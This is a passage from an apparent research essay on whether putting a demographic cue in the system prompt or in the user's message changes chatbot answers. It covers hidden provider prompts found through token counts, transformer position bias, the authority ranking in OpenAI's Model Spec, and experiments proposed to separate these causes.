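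They detected these departures by counting tokens. Each endpoint reports the length of the prompt it processed, which can be compared with the length calculated from the official template. If a short message should take 10 tokens and the endpoint consistently reports 35, something has added 25 tokens to the prompt.

The 44% doesn't mean that nearly half of the endpoints had hidden system prompts. Nine added a constant number of tokens, and five of those added only one, which could be a formatting difference. The other four added 6, 7, 12 and 25, and 25 tokens is enough for a sentence or two of instructions. The remaining departures included shorter prompts than expected and token counts that varied between calls. The method would also miss any replacement text of the same length. The scan covered only open models on one service, so the figure doesn't apply to ChatGPT or Claude.

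Even a small addition can change what a model writes. Wang and colleagues added a system message containing only a space to five small models. A standard test that compares samples of text then wrongly classified three of the five as different models. With a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens, it misclassified four. A test based on which software tool the model chose made only one such error across the five models and three system messages. A placement study that measures wording or tone is therefore probably more affected by hidden text than one that measures a choice between a few options.

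When two placements are compared, subtracting one result from the other removes the effect of any hidden text that appears in both conditions and affects both equally. Hidden text could still distort the comparison if its effect depends on placement, as with an instruction to ignore personal details in the system prompt but not those in the user's message.

The risk is greater if a provider adds a default system message only when the developer leaves the system prompt empty. Suppose an auditor puts "The user is a Christian" in the system prompt in one condition, and in the user's message with an empty system prompt in the other. Only the second condition would include the provider's text, which would cause part of the apparent placement effect. The auditor can reduce this risk by writing a neutral system message for the second condition, then checking that the reported token count exceeds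 the expected count by the same amount in both conditions.

Researchers who run an open model on their own computers have full control over the template and can inspect the exact string the model receives. Their results apply to that model with that template, which may differ from the version customers use through a hosting company.

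## Why placement matters inside a model, and where the comparison with respondents breaks down

Moving a demographic cue from the system prompt to the user's message changes its position in the token sequence and the role marker in front of it. Position can affect the output because of the network's architecture and training, and the role marker can affect it because developers train models to give some messages more authority than others. Either effect could produce results that look like a survey respondent's, though nobody designed the model's handling of position or role markers to imitate respondents.

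### Early tokens and recent tokens

Chat models are generally transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention updates each token's representation by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that score as more relevant. A causal mask limits each token to information from itself and the tokens before it. When a demographic cue comes before the question, the model can therefore use the cue to process the question, but it has to process the cue without any information from the question.

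Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that over many layers this mask favours the earliest tokens, whatever they mean. A sequence of three tokens shows why. If every token gives equal weight to itself and to each token before it, the third token's representation is made up as follows.

| Layers | From the first token | From the second | From the third |
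|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

In the second layer, the third token draws on the first token both directly and through the second token, half of which now comes from the first. Each further layer adds more indirect routes.

For longer sequences, the theorem sets a ceiling on the share that comes from token *j* after layer *t*:

share ≤ *C*(1 − (*j* − 1)*ε*)ᵗ

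Here *C* and *ε* are constants between 0 and 1. The bracket is smaller for later tokens, so their ceiling falls faster as layers accumulate, and in the limit only the first token is left. Real models don't ignore everything except their first token, as this limit would imply for a very deep model. The analysis covers only attention and leaves out the direct connections that carry each token's own information from one layer to the next. It explains a tendency but can't be used to estimate its size in a commercial chatbot.

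Positional encodings, which supply information about where tokens are, pull the other way. With one kind, attention within a layer falls exponentially with distance at a rate *m*. Wu and colleagues show that the combined influence of all the layers then peaks at a distance of about

*x** = *t*/(*e*ᵐ − 1)

tokens back. If *m* is 0.5, the peak is about 46 tokens back after 30 layers and 92 after 60. So depth favours early tokens, while faster decay favours recent ones. Rotary encoding, a popular alternative, causes a much weaker decay.

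Training data also affect which positions a model favours. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item among eight and give its label. When the match could be anywhere during training, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly. When the match was always first or last, two-layer networks with positional encodings did best at the two ends and worst in the middle, a pattern that researchers have also found in large language models. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* gives the example of a lawyer using a chatbot to find a phrase in a 30-page affidavit. The chatbot is more likely to find the phrase if it is on the first or last pages. Chat training could plausibly encourage the same pattern, since standing instructions come at the start of a conversation and the current request at the end. This is a guess, because the networks in the experiment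 learned from artificial data.

None of this explains much about the results of Neumann and colleagues or Weeber and colleagues, because both experiments used short prompts. Position should matter more in long conversations, where the architecture and the accessibility theory lead to different predictions. If accessibility depends on distance, a cue in the system prompt should steadily lose influence as the conversation grows. If the model gives the most weight to the beginning and end of its input, the same cue should keep much of its influence, and a fact the user mentioned halfway through should have the least.

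A demographic cue may not benefit even from a favoured position. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) connects the bias towards early positions with attention sinks, the first few tokens of a sequence, which receive a disproportionate share of attention. Wu and colleagues note that this happens regardless of what the tokens mean. In a chat, those tokens usually include the marker that opens the system message, so much of the extra attention could go to that marker instead of to "The user is a retired nurse". Uneven attention still has practical consequences. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) had models look up one entry in a list of 50 and traced much of the effect of position on their performance to attention.

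### The same examples on either side of the boundary

Text can move between the system prompt and the user's message without changing the order of the words. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, placed five worked examples of a task at the start or end of the system prompt, or at the start or end of the user's message. The end of the system prompt comes right before the start of the user's message, so moving the examples between those two positions changes only which side of the boundary they are on, and the general instructions still come first and the question last.

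They tested ten open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, average accuracy was as follows.

| Where the examples were | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples | 33.6% |
| Start of system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of user message | 68.7% |
| End of user message, after the question | 45.2% |

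Moving the boundary changed performance by less than one point, which was not significant. Putting the examples after the question lowered performance by more than 20 points. The order of the text therefore mattered far more than the role attached to it, at least on average.

The best placement differed among the models in that average. The smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, usually did best with examples in the system prompt, whereas Llama 3 70B did best on several tasks with them at the start of the user's message. Some models' answers also changed considerably while their accuracy changed little. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt changed more than 20% of Llama 3 3B's answers and fewer than 10% of Llama 3 70B's. Such changes matter in an audit of demographic cues because its questions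 often have no correct answer, so gains and losses in accuracy can't offset each other.

Worked examples also differ from demographic cues in a way that probably matters, because a solved problem is equally useful whoever supplies it. "The user is a Christian" from a company may mean something different from "I am a Christian" from the user, and the boundary marks that difference. The result makes a large automatic effect of the system marker less likely, but doesn't rule out an effect that depends on the content.

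The penalty for putting examples after the question suggests that it may also matter whether a demographic cue comes before or after the question. People often put the cue last, as in "Can I take ibuprofen? I'm a retired nurse". Researchers who did the same in the user condition would change the cue's order relative to the question as well as its role.

### What training attaches to the system marker

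OpenAI publishes its ranking of messages, which makes it the easiest to examine. The *Model Spec* (2025) describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave and assigns every instruction a level of authority. Only OpenAI can write system-level messages. Companies building products write developer messages, so most of what people call a system prompt belongs to the developer level.

The document ranks developer messages above user messages when their instructions conflict, but otherwise treats the two as interchangeable. For a model that followed these rules exactly, authority alone would be no reason to respond differently to a harmless fact about a nurse when it came from the developer instead of the user.

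Authority could still have an effect in two ways. First, OpenAI wants models to respect the implied intent of an instruction as well as its wording. A developer who mentions the user's job presumably wants the model to use that fact, so the fact could work as an unstated instruction. Second, if nearly everything that follows a system or developer marker in the training conversations is an instruction, a model may learn to act on whatever follows that marker, including plain facts, even if OpenAI didn't intend this. Both are hypotheses that neither the Model Spec nor the placement experiments can confirm.

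The 2025 document allows OpenAI's system-level rules to vary with characteristics of the user, such as age. A statement that the user is 15 could therefore change which rules apply if it came from OpenAI. The same statement from a user would be evidence of their age but wouldn't have the same authority.

OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the new version with its predecessor and finds the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The larger change for placement is a new subsection on context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says this subsection explains how conversations, memories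 and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting to the user's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request.

This guidance treats a fact about the user mainly as evidence. The reliability of evidence can depend on its source, but evidence isn't stronger just because its source has the authority to give the model instructions. If models behaved as OpenAI intends, placement effects for uncontroversial facts should usually be small.

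They don't always behave that way. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new version, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance with the Model Spec was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also reports better respect for the chain of command. But the overall percentages cover things like tone and personality, so they don't measure how reliably a model ranks a developer above a user. A failure rate of 13% would also be high enough to allow placement effects of three to five percentage points, the size of several that Weeber and colleagues found.

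Tests that isolate the ranking give it less support. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open models, which followed an operator's instruction less often when it was in a real system message. Eliav found that moving rules to the user turn helped some models and hurt others. Other developers' models need not follow OpenAI's ranking, but an auditor still can't assume that the system marker always makes text more influential, even for instructions, which the ranking was written for.

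### A transcript that doesn't fade

Survey theories of accessibility assume that human memory is limited, but a model receives the earlier conversation again as input each time it produces a reply. A demographic cue is therefore still in the input, word for word, however long ago the user typed it.

This doesn't mean that the cue keeps the same influence. Attention weights within a layer add up to one, so additional text competes with the cue for a share. Suppose that a cue is a single token whose relevance score is *s* higher than the score of each of *n* other tokens. Its share of the attention is then

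*e*ˢ/(*e*ˢ + *n*)

| Cue's advantage, *s* | Share among 100 other tokens | Share among 1,000 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 2% |
| 8 | 97% | 75% |

The scores are invented, and a real model has many separate attention calculations in each layer. Still, the formula produces something like the set-size principle from survey research, under which each piece of information counts for less as more is added. The formula also shows that the principle should fail when a cue closely matches what the question needs. Such a cue can keep most of its share in a long prompt, while a weakly related one loses almost all of its share. As the prompt grows, a user's religion might therefore continue to affect a request for a funeral reading long after it has stopped affecting a request for a recipe.

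Respondents and models differ more clearly in how time affects them. A respondent who takes an hour's break between two questions may forget the first. If a user leaves a chat for an hour and the application adds nothing to the transcript, the model receives the same input as it would have without the break. Only intervening text can weaken the cue, so experiments on delays in people have no direct counterpart in models.

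In one exception, a cue disappears completely. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, OpenAI shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant information. This could remove an early remark about the user's job, while a profile that the application reinserts each time would remain. The model would seem to have forgotten the remark, but the software that assembles the prompt would have removed it.

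In people, accessibility also covers the associations that a reminder brings to mind, and models have something closer to a counterpart for this. Training links "Christian" with many other words and ideas, and the cue can make those more likely in the reply. This kind of accessibility doesn't depend on forgetting, and it is probably the part of the survey theory most likely to apply to models.

### What models have learned about questionnaires

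One objection to comparing language models with survey respondents is that the models have no memory of survey conventions. This is true of separate calls to a model. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, with about 1,000 runs per study and a new call for each, so earlier runs could not affect later ones. Unlike a person who remembers earlier questionnaires, a model keeps nothing from one call to the next unless someone, or a memory feature, saves the results and adds them to the next prompt.

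But a model can follow a convention without remembering when it learned it. Developers train models on large amounts of text from books and the internet, including interviews, arguments, customer service exchanges and presumably many questionnaires. The people who wrote that text mostly followed conversational norms. If someone in a story has just answered "How is your wife?", the reply to "And how is your family?" will usually be about the children. A model that learns to predict such replies has learned something about avoiding repetition, whether or not it has a concept of politeness.

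Of the two survey explanations, conversational norms probably leave more evidence in the training text. Almost every dialogue shows traces of them, while question-order effects on opinions are harder to find because pollsters usually publish percentages instead of each respondent's answers in sequence. A model's training text could include the finding that 88% of Americans were dissatisfied without including any of the interviews behind it. The model would then have a better chance of learning how people take turns in conversation than how thinking about George W. Bush shifts a person's view of the country.

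Later training adds norms that ordinary respondents don't have. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on text formatted as conversations, in which the model plays only the assistant. The 2025 Model Spec also contains a rule similar to Grice's maxim of relevance. When it is unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should "err on the side of assuming that the earlier context is still relevant", but it should also consider cues such as the time between messages.

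Such a rule could produce assimilation to an earlier demographic cue, for reasons that resemble the norm of relevance in people. But a company can rewrite the rule, so two versions of the same model might follow different norms a few months apart, whereas survey researchers can usually assume that respondents understand questions in much the same way from spring to autumn. A prediction about a chatbot based on conversational norms therefore needs to specify the model version.

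### The same function or only the same output

A model and a respondent could be functionally equivalent in a limited sense, despite working differently, if the same changes affect both and the same irrelevant changes affect neither. Giving the same answer under one set of conditions is not enough. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch can show the same time on a shelf, but only the pendulum clock stops when both are laid on their sides.

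Survey theories could apply to language models because they describe what information enters a judgment and how people interpret a question, without specifying what neurons do. Attention in a model favours relevant pieces of information and dilutes weak ones. Models also learn conversational habits from human text, and chat training reinforces some of them. Salecha found that models moved towards socially desirable answers as more of a personality questionnaire became visible, much as a person might after working out what the test was for. Someone who believes in functional equivalence could also point out that several of the worst failures come from old or very small models. Better models predict human text more accurately, and that should include the effects of context.

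A model and human respondents can show similar order effects even when their answers are related in different ways. In one of their 14 studies, Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on satisfaction with one's relationship and with life as a whole. Question order changed the association between GPT-3.5's two answers by only 0.06 on the transformed scale (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), which is much closer to Many Labs 2's −0.07 than to the original 0.48. But GPT-3.5's answers were negatively correlated, whereas people's were positively correlated. In runs where the model's answer gave higher satisfaction with the relationship, satisfaction with life tended to be lower.

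Park and colleagues put the whole survey in the prompt, so GPT-3.5 had both questions in its input before it answered either. Someone who answers the life question first in an interview doesn't yet know that a question about the relationship is coming. Swapping the order is therefore a different treatment for a model than for a respondent, unless researchers show the model one question at a time.

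The effects of irrelevant changes are harder still to reconcile with equivalence between models and respondents. Swapping the letters attached to "yes" and "no" reversed or removed order effects in Kang's audit, and typos changed the answers of every model that Tjuatja and colleagues tested. GPT-3.5 described itself as conservative in 99.6% of Park and colleagues' runs, then as liberal in 99.3% when they reversed the answer options. Response order affects people's answers too, but no plausible human population would change its reported politics that completely because the options were reordered.

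For question-order effects, the evidence so far suggests that models resemble human respondents only in their output, not in how they produce it. The question is less settled for placement effects, because chat training directly encourages models to adapt answers to the listener, and hardly anyone has tested how they do it. A model might also resemble people in one respect and not another. For example, it might use a relevant fact that a user volunteers much as a helpful stranger would, but give that fact more or less weight because of a marker the stranger would never see.

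### Experiments that could tell the causes apart

The table gives predictions for a cue that starts in the system prompt. Each entry describes what would happen to the cue's influence on the reply if the cause at the top of the column acted alone.

| Change | Position in the sequence | Trained authority | Conversational norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the system marker with a user marker, keeping the order | None | Weaker | Possibly stronger, since the user has volunteered the fact |
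| Add unrelated text before the cue | Weaker if early position matters | None | None |
| Give a routine administrative reason for the cue | None | None | Weaker |

Replacing the marker cleanly requires three layouts, all with a neutral label such as "User's religion: Christian". The first puts the label in a system message and the question in a user message. The second puts them in separate user messages, and the third puts them in the same user message. The first and second differ in role, while the second and third differ in whether a message boundary separates the label from the question. Weeber and colleagues compared something like the first with the third, which changes both the role and the boundary. The factorial design described earlier could then add distance and instructions as factors.

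Adding unrelated text before the cue helps separate the accessibility and early-position explanations because it moves the cue away from the start without changing its distance from the question. If accessibility matters, there is little reason to expect a change, apart from some dilution, since the cue is just as recent as before. If early position matters, the cue should lose influence. Adding text between the cue and the question doesn't separate the explanations as well, because it makes the cue less recent but leaves it just as early.

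Researchers can test whether the model treats the cue as a hint about what the user wants by giving a reason for its presence. The prompt could explain that "the app records every customer's occupation", which would give a person less reason to think the occupation mattered to this particular question. The comparison prompt should give the same explanation for another fact, such as the customer's preferred language, so that the length and most of the words stay the same. If the occupation has less effect only when the explanation applies to it, distance can't be the cause. Researchers should run this test under both markers, because a model might take the explanation as a developer's implied instruction to ignore the occupation.

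Researchers could also test base models, which have not yet had chat training, by presenting the conversation as a script with plain labels for the company and the customer. If moving the cue between speakers already had the expected effect, the effect would not require role training. If the effect appeared only in the chat version, that would suggest it came from later training, but not specifically from learning about authority, because that training also teaches the model to be an assistant. A cleaner test would train two copies of a base model on the same conversations and teach only one of them that developers outrank users. Any difference between their placement effects on harmless facts would then have to come from learning the ranking.

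Researchers who can alter a model's internal calculations could test position more directly. *Mitigate Position Bias* identifies values in the model's internal state that rise or fall steadily with a token's position, and traces position bias partly to them. Adjusting those values without changing the prompt should shrink a placement effect that depends on position. If the adjustment removes position bias on other tasks but leaves the placement effect unchanged, the role marker becomes the more likely cause.
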